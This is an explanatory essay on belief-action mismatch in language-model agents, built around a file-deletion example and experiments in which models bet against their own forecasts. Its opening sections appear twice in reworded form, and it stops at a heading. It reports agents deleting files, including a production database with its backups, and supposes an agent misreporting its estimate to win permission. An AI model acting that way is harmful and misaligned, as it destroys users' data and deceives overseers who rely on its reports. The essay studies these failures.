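# Inconsistent Beliefs and Actions in Language-Model Agents as a Safety Concern

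## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. People now use such models to answer questions, write code and carry out work on a computer. A model will usually give a number when asked how likely something is, but it may then act as though the number were quite different when a decision depends on it. This is called belief-action inconsistency, or "mismatch" for short. "Belief" here means only an estimate of how likely something is, with no claim about consciousness. For example, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models often forecast an event and then bet on it in a direction inconsistent with their forecast.

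Some researchers consider this inconsistency a safety problem because anyone who supervises an AI system relies heavily on its reports of its own estimates. Others think that the effect is small in the strongest models, that it comes partly from how researchers measure it, or that developers can train or prompt it away.

### Agents, and a file that may be the only copy

The concern is mainly about agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts to it. A developer turns a language model into an agent by wrapping it in code called a harness, which builds each prompt, passes the model's commands to outside tools and feeds the results back to the model. This loop runs without a person directing each turn. A sequential task, such as repairing a large program or looking after a server,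 has many steps, and earlier actions and observations affect later ones.

Mistakes with files are a familiar problem in such work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of these, 39% involved deletions, and 42% caused harm outside the project the agent was working on.

So take an agent that is clearing space on a disk and comes to an old archive. Asked how likely it is that this is the only copy, it answers 30%. Deleting the archive gains 1 unit of value in freed space, whether or not another copy exists. Losing the only copy costs 10 units, and leaving the archive alone is worth nothing either way. If *p* is the probability that no other copy exists, then

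expected value of deleting = 1 − 10*p*

which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. At 30% it comes to −2. The agent deletes the archive anyway, and that is a mismatch: an action that the model's belief, together with the stated goal and payoffs, rules out.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in experiments where models make decisions, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The payoffs put the correct threshold at 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%, and the paper words each threshold in three ways: as a cut-off probability, as the relative severity of the two possible errors, and as a bet. In the archive example, wrongly deleting the archive leaves the agent 9 units worse off than keeping it (the loss of 10, less the 1 gained), while needlessly keeping it forgoes 1 unit. Under the paper's scheme, this nine-to-one ratio gives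 a threshold of 10%.

The verdict depends on the agent's payoffs and goal as well as the probability it reports. If the penalty for losing the only copy were 2 units, deletion would be right at any probability below 50%, and the agent that reports 30% would be acting sensibly. An agent told to wipe the disk before the machine is sold would also have no reason to spare the archive. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory of rational choice, in which an action follows from beliefs about the unknown fact and preferences over outcomes together. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that we can therefore rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. To reach a verdict, we have to hold some of those beliefs or preferences fixed.

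Experimenters usually specify the goal and the payoffs in the prompt, but the model may not pursue that goal. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, propose testing this by guaranteeing the outcome through other means and seeing whether the model changes what it does. An agent that deletes files to free space should stop once it learns that the disk has plenty. If it keeps deleting, it was probably not trying to free space, and the calculation above used the wrong payoffs.

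Risk aversion can also make an agent look inconsistent when it isn't. Smolin and Wilder mention a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1, which may be because the model is risk-averse. Risk aversion doesn't explain the behavior of the agent with the archive, because a cautious agent would want even more certainty before deleting.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, quantify this definition. They split a decision into a belief about the situation, a preference over outcomes, and whatever mechanism turns the two into an action. Their "belief-action gap" is the difference in expected value, under the agent's own belief, between the best action and the one it chose. In the archive example, the best action is worth 0 and the chosen one −2, so the gap is 2 units. They also describe failures that can be identified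 with hardly any arithmetic. In a simple grid maze, a model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and still chose to move that way. A model's failure to act on a diagnosis or method it has correctly stated is called the knowing-doing gap.

### Where the 30% comes from

Pal and colleagues measure beliefs in three ways. The simplest is to prompt the model for a final probability between 0 and 1 and take the number it writes as its belief.

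The next uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every candidate. The experimenter asks whether the archive is the only copy, allows only "T" or "F" as an answer, and takes

belief = P(T) / (P(T) + P(F))

so that a model with 0.24 on "T" and 0.56 on "F" has a belief of 0.30, whatever letter it goes on to print.

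Repeated sampling does not require access to those probabilities. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times with randomness on and counts the answers. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers and measured the share that matched the model's answer with randomness off. If that answer is "another copy exists" and 70 of the 100 match it, the estimated belief that the archive is the only copy is again 30%.

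I chose those figures so that all three agree. Real figures often don't, and Pal and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on the single best method".

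## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. People now use such models to answer questions, write code and carry out work on a computer. A model will usually give a number when asked how likely something is, but it may then act as though the number were quite different when it makes a decision that depends on it. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models often forecast events and then place bets that contradict their own forecasts. This is called belief-action inconsistency, or "mismatch" for short. "Belief" here means only an estimate of how likely something is, and implies nothing about consciousness.

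Some researchers consider the inconsistency between an agent's beliefs and actions a safety problem, because people who supervise an AI system rely heavily on the system's reports of its own estimates. Others think the inconsistency is small in the strongest models, comes partly from how researchers measure it, or can be removed through training or prompting.

### Agents, and a file that may be the only copy

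The concern is mainly about agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts to it. A developer turns a language model into an agent by adding a harness, code that builds each prompt, passes the model's commands to outside tools and feeds the results back to the model. This loop runs without a person directing each turn. A sequential task, such as repairing a large program or looking after a server, has many steps, with earlier actions and observations affecting later ones.

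Mistakes with files are a well-documented risk of such work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Deletions made up 39% of these cases, and 42% caused harm outside the project the agent was working on.

So take an agent that is clearing space on a disk and comes to an old file. Asked how likely it is that this is the only copy, it answers 30%. Deleting the file gains 1 unit of value in freed space, whether or not another copy exists. Losing the only copy costs 10 units, and leaving the file alone is worth nothing either way. If *p* is the probability that no other copy exists, then

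expected value of deleting = 1 − 10*p*

which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. At 30% it comes to −2. The agent deletes the file anyway, and that is a mismatch: an action that the model's belief, together with the stated goal and payoffs, rules out.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies the same arithmetic in experiments. It gave models decisions, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, with payoffs that put the correct threshold at 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. It worded each threshold in three ways: as a cut-off probability, as how much worse one error is than the other, and as a bet. In the file example, wrongly deleting the file leaves the agent 9 units worse off than keeping it (the loss of 10, less the 1 gained), while needlessly keeping it forgoes 1 unit. That nine-to-one ratio corresponds to the paper's 10% threshold.

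The verdict depends on the payoffs and on the agent's goal. If losing the only copy meant a loss of 2 units, deletion would be right at any probability under 50%, and the agent that reports 30% would be acting sensibly. An agent told to wipe the disk before the machine is sold has no reason to spare the file. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory of rational choice, in which an action follows from beliefs about the unknown fact together with preferences over outcomes. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that an observer can therefore rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to whoever produced it, so reaching a verdict requires holding some of those beliefs or preferences fixed.

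Experimenters usually specify the goal and the payoffs in the prompt, but the model may not pursue that goal. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, propose testing this by guaranteeing the outcome by other means and seeing whether the model changes what it does. An agent that deletes files to free disk space should stop once it learns that the disk has plenty. If it keeps deleting, it was probably not trying to free space, and the sum above used the wrong payoffs.

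An agent's attitude to risk can also make its actions seem inconsistent with its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1, which might reflect risk aversion. Risk aversion can't explain what the agent with the file did, because a cautious agent would need even more certainty before deleting.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, turn the definition into a quantity. They split a decision into a belief about the situation, a preference over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. Their "belief-action gap" is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. In the file example, the best action is worth 0 and the chosen one −2, so the gap is 2 units. They also describe failures that need hardly any arithmetic. In a simple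 grid maze, a model correctly reported that one direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. When a model states the correct diagnosis or method but doesn't act on it, the failure is usually called a knowing-doing gap.

### Where the 30% comes from

Pal and colleagues measure a model's beliefs in three ways. The simplest is to prompt the model for a final probability between 0 and 1 and treat the number it writes as its belief.

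Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every candidate. The experimenter asks whether the file is the only copy, allows only "T" or "F" as an answer, and takes

belief = P(T) / (P(T) + P(F))

so that a model with 0.24 on "T" and 0.56 on "F" has a belief of 0.30, whichever letter it goes on to print.

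Repeated sampling doesn't require access to those probabilities. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times with randomness switched on and counts the answers. Pal and colleagues drew 100 answers and calculated the share that matched the model's answer with randomness off. If that answer is "another copy exists" and 70 of the 100 match it, the model's belief that the file is the only copy is again measured at 30%.

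All three methods agree in this invented case, but in practice they often don't, and Pal and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on the single best method". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that an answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence in it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of factual questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average probability rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing this text also changed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the answers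 were right.

Those are confidences in quiz answers, and an agent's estimates about a disk may vary less between methods. Still, one method could measure a belief at 30%, which would make the deletion a mismatch, while another could measure the same belief at 8%, which would make the deletion sound.

These readings are all reported beliefs, because the experimenter gets them by asking the model. Researchers also use two less direct estimates. They decode an internal belief from the model's hidden activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, using a simple trained classifier called a probe. They infer a latent belief, as Smolin and Wilder do, from many of the model's answers and decisions. It is the single number that best predicts the model's other answers and decisions.

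### Errors that resemble a mismatch

If the agent had reported 2%, deleted the file, and destroyed the only copy, the loss would be the same, but the action would have followed from the report. The agent would have had a false belief, and the remedy would be to search for backups before deleting. A well-known accident in April 2026 seems to be of this type. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent, when asked for an explanation, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not verified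 this. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what it estimated at the time, but if this one is accurate, the agent acted on its belief.

A model can state inaccurate beliefs and also fail to act on them, and *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores these failures separately. It tested three open models in games where players cannot see everything. The models' stated beliefs differed from the probabilities implied by the game's equilibrium strategies by 0.25 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their actions also matched their stated beliefs poorly. Where actions varied with the state of the game, agreement was at most 0.19 above chance.

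Poor calibration shows up only over many estimates. An agent might estimate that each of a thousand files has a 5% chance of being the only copy, when in fact a quarter of them are. If the payoffs justify deletion at a 5% risk, the agent acts consistently with its beliefs when it deletes them all. Yamin and colleagues describe such a decision maker as holding miscalibrated beliefs "in good faith". A well-calibrated agent can still have a mismatch between its beliefs and its actions. The files it rates at 30% may be only copies exactly 30% of the time, and it may delete them even though the payoffs don't justify that risk.

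Belief incoherence is a conflict among the beliefs themselves, whatever the model does. If the agent gives 30% to "this is the only copy" and, asked separately, 95% to "another copy exists", the two add up to 125%, and they recommend opposite actions. In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested four models of that period with sums of this sort. For any two events A and B, for instance,

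P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and none of the four was perfectly coherent across their set of identities. Coherence does not guarantee truth: somebody who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and 40% of tails is coherent and wrong. Beliefs can also be incoherent over time, as when an agent learns that last night's backup failed and lowers its estimate that the file is the only copy. Plain self-contradiction is a close relative. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies it with a game of twenty questions, in which a model has to keep to one secret object and may give answers that no single object could satisfy.

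Lying is harder to separate from a mismatch. An agent might act on an estimate of 2% but tell the user 30% to mislead them. Deleting the file then fits its actual estimate but conflicts with its report. The same pattern can arise without any intent to deceive, since fine-tuning may teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues point out. An observer who has only the report and the action cannot tell either case from a true mismatch. Conversely, an agent whose own estimate is 30% may report 2% to get permission and then delete the file. A test that compares only the report and the action would pass this agent because the two agree.

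An agent's belief can also change between the report and the action. If the agent reports 30%, then lists another directory, finds a second copy and deletes the first, it has revised its estimate for a good reason. The estimate can also change without new evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. An agent that reasons afresh between the question and the decision may therefore reach a different estimate and act on that. Yamin and colleagues ask for the belief and the action in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. This is sensible, but the belief and the action can then come from different passages of reasoning.

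Variation between runs can make an agent's beliefs and actions appear mismatched even when they match within every run. Suppose the agent estimates 30% and keeps the file in half of its runs, and estimates 4% and deletes it in the other half. Each run is consistent, but an experimenter who pairs a report from one run with an action from another will find mismatches. How much this matters depends on the model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when they answer the same question repeatedly, whereas models fine-tuned on narrow tasks typically do so often. Wilder raises the underlying question of whether the belief belongs to the model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. A related term, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated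 runs rather than from a steady bias, so it is zero for an agent that wrongly deletes the file every time.

### The argument in seven premises

The safety argument leads from single mismatches to serious harm. Pal and colleagues supply its start, and other researchers' worries about autonomous agents supply much of the rest. In full it runs:

1. Models often act against the beliefs they report.
2. Those reports capture something that guides action, so the departure is real.
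3. Mismatches build up over the many steps of a sequential task.
4. They make an agent's behaviour hard to predict.
5. They weaken oversight, meaning the work of people or tools that check what an agent intends, does or did and have the power to stop or correct it.
6. They are not easily corrected.
7. The resulting failures are serious.

Premises 1 and 2 pull against each other. If reports had no bearing on action, there would be no reason to describe the deletion as a departure from what the agent believed; the 30% would be just a string of text. If reports guided action perfectly, there would be no mismatches. The argument needs reports that usually guide action and fail to do so often enough to matter. (Philosophers who take a belief to be whatever best predicts action would put the point more strongly.)

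Premise 3 extends the argument from single decisions to agents, but much of the evidence covers only single decisions. Smolin and Wilder tested only one-off decisions and left other tasks to future work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when autonomous agents should hold back, argues that uncertainty about the right action at one step carries forward to the next, and that an early irreversible action limits what anyone can correct later. The paper concerns uncertainty in general, so it does not show whether mismatches accumulate in the same way.

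A mismatch between an agent's reported beliefs and its actions does not by itself make the agent unpredictable. An agent that deletes every file it finds, whatever probability it reports, is inconsistent but predictable. Premise 4 therefore requires the mismatches to be irregular, or at least hard to predict from past behaviour. The worry about oversight is partly separate, because a supervisor who reads "30%" will expect the agent to leave the file alone and may turn to something else. *Designing for Doubt* adds that agents typically proceed without telling anyone, recording the assumption they made, or giving a person a chance to step in.

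Critics have two main replies. The first is that the errors are small. Yamin and colleagues found only small discrepancies between reports and decisions in the strongest models they tested. This directly challenges premise 1 and weakens premises 3 and 7, since rare or minor errors give later errors less to build on and do less damage. A version of this reply challenges premise 2. Pal and colleagues themselves allow that some of the inconsistency may be an artefact of poor methods of extracting a model's confidence. But "small" can refer to how often a mismatch occurs or to how much harm it does, and an agent that goes wrong once in a thousand deletions may do so on a production database.

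The other reply is that developers can easily correct the errors, for instance by having the model state its belief before it acts, as Pal and colleagues suggest. This contradicts premise 6. If the correction works at every step, it also weakens premise 3, because no errors are left to accumulate. If the stated probability reliably determines the next action, supervisors would also have much of what they lack under premise 5. The correction must come before the action, because a deleted file with no other copy may be impossible to recover.

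## Models that bet against their own forecasts

The first premise, that models often act against the beliefs they report, depends heavily on experiments that Pal and colleagues released in November 2025. They tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). All seven are now out of date, and Smolin and Wilder found that probability answers and bets were largely coherent in the most capable models they tested in 2026.

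Of the three experiments, only the betting one tests for a mismatch between belief and action in the strict sense, because it is the only one that gave the models stated payoffs. The other two test how models revise an estimate and when they defend an answer.

### How to bet on a 60% forecast

Pal and colleagues took 366 betting questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The questions opened after 1 January 2025, too late for any of the models to have seen the answers in training. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured each model's belief both from the probability it wrote and from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "T" and "F". They then gave the model $100 of imaginary capital, showed it a market price for the same question, and asked it to bet.

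The model had to maximise one of two payoffs. Under the linear rule it maximised its expected money. Under the logarithmic rule it maximised the expected logarithm of its money, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The best bet under the logarithmic rule follows a formula called the Kelly criterion, which Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, write out for a market where a share costs the market price and pays $1 if the event happens. If *p* is the bettor's belief in Yes and *m* is the price, the share of capital to stake is

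on Yes, when *p* > *m*: (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

on No, when *p* < *m*: (*m* − *p*) / *m*

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market price is 70%. By the model's own estimate, a Yes share is worth 60 cents but costs 70, while a No share is worth 40 cents but costs 30. The model should therefore bet on No, even though it thinks Yes is more likely. It should stake (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.70 of the $100, or about $14. Under the linear rule, it should still bet on No but stake the full $100, because each dollar bet on No returns $1.33 on average.

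Pal and colleagues scored each bet on its direction and on how far it was from the best bet. The direction matched the model's belief at most 79% of the time for any combination of model, payoff rule and belief measure. Several models, including the GPT models, chose the wrong side more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

For distance, they compared the models with two simple baselines, one that never bets and one that bets as if every event had a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic rule, most models landed further from their own best bet than either baseline did. This partly reflects how small the best bets are. In the example above, never betting misses the best stake by about $14, and so does the 50% baseline, which puts about $29 on No. A model that put $30 on No would pick the right side but land slightly further from the best bet than either baseline. The direction score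 is better evidence of a mismatch, because a model that picks the right side but sizes its bets badly can still pass.

The direction measure counts trivial and serious errors alike. If the model's belief were 69% and the price 70%, the best bet would be $1.43 on No. A $1 bet on Yes would count as a full mismatch, even though its expected loss would be almost nothing. The models also had to bet, so a model whose belief equalled the price had no correct side to choose.

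### Backing the likelier outcome

People who know little about betting often bet on whatever they think will happen. A model that did this would bet on Yes in the 60% example, and the bet would count as inconsistent on the direction score. Such a model would choose the wrong side only when its belief fell between 50% and the price.

How often this policy picks the wrong side depends on the questions. If beliefs and prices were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would do so a quarter of the time. The resulting 75% match rate is close to the best of any model in the study. A model whose forecasts were usually a little more cautious than the market's would do far worse, and could easily pick the wrong side on most questions.

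Some models forecast more cautiously than the market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with market prices for events that went on to happen. Most forecasts were close to the price but less extreme, and Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a near-certain forecast even when the market price implied near-certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. The models had market data in their prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how cautious they would have been without it.

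These bets would count as mismatches, but fairly mild ones. The model's belief would still determine its action, though through the wrong decision rule, and anyone who knew the rule could work out the bet from the forecast. Pal and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong-side bets were on the outcome the model thought likelier, so we can't tell from their results how much of the inconsistency this rule explains.

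Newer models certainly differ in their betting policies. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets of up to $100, with web access to bookmakers' odds. The models picked the same likeliest result in 92% of matches. Their bets were much less alike:

| Model | Bets placed | Share of bets against the market's favourite |
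|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 58% |

These figures show that nearly identical forecasts can accompany very different bets, so an observer needs to know a model's betting policy as well as its belief. They don't measure how often bets contradict forecasts, because a bet against the favourite can be the right one given the forecast, as in the Kelly example. Claude's loss of 18% of what it staked doesn't establish a mismatch either, since its forecasts could have been wrong where they departed from the odds, or it could have been unlucky.

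### Whether the forecast and the bet used the same belief

Pal and colleagues asked models for their beliefs without showing them the market price, but showed it when asking for bets. A sensible forecaster might change its estimate on seeing the price. The "market" was a crowd of forecasters on Metaculus, where users buy no shares and stake no money, as the site's *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Metaculus also reports that events the crowd rates at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time, which is a good reason to take the crowd seriously.

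But moving a forecast part of the way to the market price shouldn't change the side of the bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that it has the same effect as staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet. If a model started at 60% and moved halfway to a price of 70%, its forecast would be 65%. Its best bet would still be on No, but would shrink from about $14 to about $7.

The price could matter more if the model moved its estimate nearly all the way to it. A model at 69% is so close to the price that a small change in its estimate would put it on the other side. In the World Cup experiment, where models could look up the odds, Ding and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the models' forecasts and the market's. They took this to mean that the models were repeating the price with slight changes, although the models and the market also had much of the same news. If the models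 in the betting experiment also stayed close to the price, many of their wrong-side bets may reflect tiny differences between belief and price.

Reasoning is a bigger problem for the token-probability beliefs, because the model can't reason before giving a single-letter answer. For the bet, Pal and colleagues allowed the model to reason and told it to form its own estimate first. A model might give Yes a 60% chance in its immediate answer and 80% after reasoning. If the price were 70%, a bet on Yes would be correct given the 80% estimate, but it would be scored as a mismatch with the 60%.

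The probability a model puts on a single letter may also be a poor measure of its belief. The researchers asked the model to answer "T" if it thought the event would happen. A model that considered the event 60% likely could reasonably answer "T" every time, and so put nearly all its probability on that letter. Betting on No at the 70% price would be correct for this model, but the formula would record a belief close to 100% and count the bet as a mismatch.

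Neither problem applies to the written probabilities, which the model gave after any analysis it chose to do. Mismatches appeared there too, so these problems can't explain the whole result. Still, the model may have reasoned separately about the forecast and the bet. A cleaner test would have had the model write down the estimate it formed while betting, and scored the bet against that estimate.

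It is also unclear what the models were told about the market. In the body of the paper, Pal and colleagues say they stressed that it was "fair and arbitrage-free". In the prompt they print, the payouts match the prices, but the market is "inefficient and may not reflect the true odds". Both descriptions can be true if "fair" means only that the bookmaker takes no cut. But a model that took "fair" to mean accurate should have adopted the price as its belief, and then no bet would have been worth making. The printed wording suits the experiment better because it gives the model a reason to rely on its own estimate.

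### A coin toss as a control

The models may have bet against their forecasts because they couldn't work out a good bet. To check, Pal and colleagues had them bet on a fair coin with the market price of heads at 25% or 75%, under both payoff rules. Under the logarithmic rule, the correct bet is $33 on heads at 25% and $33 on tails at 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every bet exactly right. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always chose the right side but sometimes staked the wrong amount. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four cases, so its other bets are weak evidence of its beliefs.

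The prompt for this control contains an error in one of its two sample bets, both of which assume a market price of 25%. The sample for a belief of 35% is $13.3 on Yes, which is correct. The sample for a belief of 15% is $13.3 on No, but the formula gives (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.25, or $40. Because the sample is still on the right side, the error could have distorted the size of the models' bets but is unlikely to have affected their direction. The best three models evidently coped with it.

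The coin-toss control makes it hard to argue that GPT-4o failed on the real questions because it couldn't do the arithmetic. It also counts against a policy of always following the market's favourite, which would have bet on the wrong side of every coin toss. But the control doesn't test the two most important explanations. One is that the model bets on whichever outcome it thinks is more likely, which a fair coin can't test because both outcomes are equally likely. The other is that the model's belief changes between forecast and bet, but its belief about a coin couldn't change much because the probability of heads is well known.

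The sample bets in the prompts could also have affected the results. The coin-toss prompt had a sample bet on each side, whereas the printed prompt for the Metaculus questions had only one, $18.3 on Yes. A model that imitated the sample would lean towards Yes whatever it believed.

### Steady bets

Pal and colleagues also compared the sides each model chose under the linear and logarithmic rules. The right side is always the same under both. They report a correlation of around 85–90% and conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' beliefs.

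If the mismatches were random slips, the two sets of bets would agree much less. Take a model that matches its belief 79% of the time, the best rate in the study, and suppose that the remaining 21% are independent slips. Two bets on the same question would then fall on the same side only about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). For a model that matched half the time, it would be 50%. Reading the reported figure as a rate of agreement, random slips of about 5–8% would be enough to explain all the disagreement between the two sets, which leaves most of the mismatches unexplained. (If the figure is a correlation coefficient in the strict sense, the agreement was probably higher still.)

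So each model seems to have followed a fairly steady policy. It may have bet on the more likely outcome, leaned towards Yes, or acted on an estimate it formed while betting, which differed from the one it reported. The agreement doesn't show which, and it doesn't rule out errors in measuring belief, because a faulty measurement would make the model appear to bet on the wrong side under both payoff rules.

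### More evidence, worse estimates

The model takes no action in the updating experiment, so the experiment concerns belief incoherence. Pal and colleagues used 767 patient records from a standard diabetes dataset. They showed the model a random part of a record, such as the number of pregnancies and the glucose level, and measured its belief that the patient was diabetic. They then revealed the rest and measured the belief again.

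Bayes' theorem gives the second belief that the first one implies. If *D* is diabetes and *E* is the new evidence, then, with everything conditional on the part of the record already seen,

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*E* | not *D*) (1 − P(*D*))]

The researchers also asked the model for the two likelihoods, P(*E* | *D*) and P(*E* | not *D*). Suppose a model starts at 30%, and its likelihoods make the new measurements four times as probable in a diabetic patient as in a healthy one. Its estimate should rise to about 63%. If it rises only to 40%, the model has updated too little given its own likelihoods.

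The gap between the reported and calculated beliefs was large. The mean squared gap, or Brier score, was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. Pal and colleagues convert these scores into mismatches of about 24% for Llama and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest gap. But they report "up to a 30% average difference" in the abstract.

The two figures may describe the same data. The 50% is a root mean square, the square root of 0.25, which gives extra weight to large errors. Because no gap can exceed 100%, a mean square of 0.25 is compatible with an average gap anywhere from 25% to 50%. An average of 30% would mean that the model was close to the answer Bayes' theorem gives for many patients and far off for others. But the paper doesn't explain where the 30% comes from, so this is only a plausible reading.

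More surprisingly, the extra evidence usually made the estimates worse. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised belief predicted the actual diagnosis less well than both the first belief and the belief calculated with Bayes' theorem from the likelihoods the model supplied. Those likelihoods were probably good enough to make the calculated belief meaningful, since worthless ones would hardly have improved the predictions.

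All of these beliefs came from single-letter answers, because the models often refused to give a probability of diabetes. A model asked for a verdict may move much closer to certainty once it has the full record, even if its underlying estimate changes only a little, and the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. There were no written probabilities to check this against.

A study from the same year gives a more favourable picture. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, from five families. They measured, for instance, how far a remark about someone's reading tastes shifted a model's probabilities between Shakespeare and Jane Austen as that person's favourite author. For two options *A* and *B*, the theorem requires

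change in log [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] = log [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)]

The score is the correlation between the two sides across 6,460 cases. It rose with model size, from 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But every model moved too little. The largest Qwen model, with nearly 15 billion parameters, moved only about 48% as far as it should have.

The studies are easier to reconcile than they look because they used different measures and tested different models. A model can get a high correlation by updating in the right direction, and by more when the evidence is stronger, even if it always moves only half as far as it should. Its Brier score would be worse for moving too little. Imran and colleagues also tested no fine-tuned models and none above 15 billion parameters, so their finding that larger models update better doesn't conflict with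 the diabetes result, where the small Llama model came closer to Bayes' theorem than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Standing by an answer

In the last experiment, Pal and colleagues asked a model a question, challenged its answer, for instance by saying it was wrong, and recorded whether the model stuck to the answer or gave way. Their standard, which *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* also uses, is that a model shouldn't give way more often when it is more confident. They didn't assume any ideal rate of giving way.

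To score this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated how often the model stuck to its answer in each group. The score is the rank correlation between confidence and this rate. It is +1 if the rate rises with every step up in confidence and −1 if it falls with every step. They used four sets of questions: predicting the output of code, short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM-Symbolic). They measured token confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true, and for the three open models they also measured confidence by repeated sampling.

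| Questions | Llama, sampling | Llama, token | Mistral, sampling | Mistral, token | GPT-4o, token | Gemini 2.5 Pro, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | 0.64 | −0.89 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.76 | −0.47 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o did well on all four sets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than random on GPQA. Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency on one kind of question is a poor predictor of consistency on another. The results in the table also depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On SimpleQA, Llama is reasonably consistent when confidence is measured by sampling but almost perfectly inconsistent when it is measured by token probability, even though Llama was defending the same answers. This counts against premise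 2, which requires at least one of these measures to capture the belief that guides the model.

The score also depends only on the order of the groups, so a model whose rate of sticking rose from 50% to just 51% could still score +1. It doesn't measure good judgement either. GPT-4o mini had the highest average score, 0.88, but it was only 8 percentage points more likely to stick to a right answer than to a wrong one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 0.44, the difference was 34 points. A user would probably prefer Gemini's behaviour. The researchers could raise some of the scores by changing the prompt or the model's activations.

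Yamin and colleagues criticise the study for having no formal account of when beliefs and actions should correspond. This criticism seems too harsh for the betting experiment, where the belief, the price and the payoff rule determine which side of the bet is right. It is more justified for the answer-defence experiment, which has no payoffs and so can't show that any single decision to abandon an answer was a mistake.

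### Seven models are too few for the correlations

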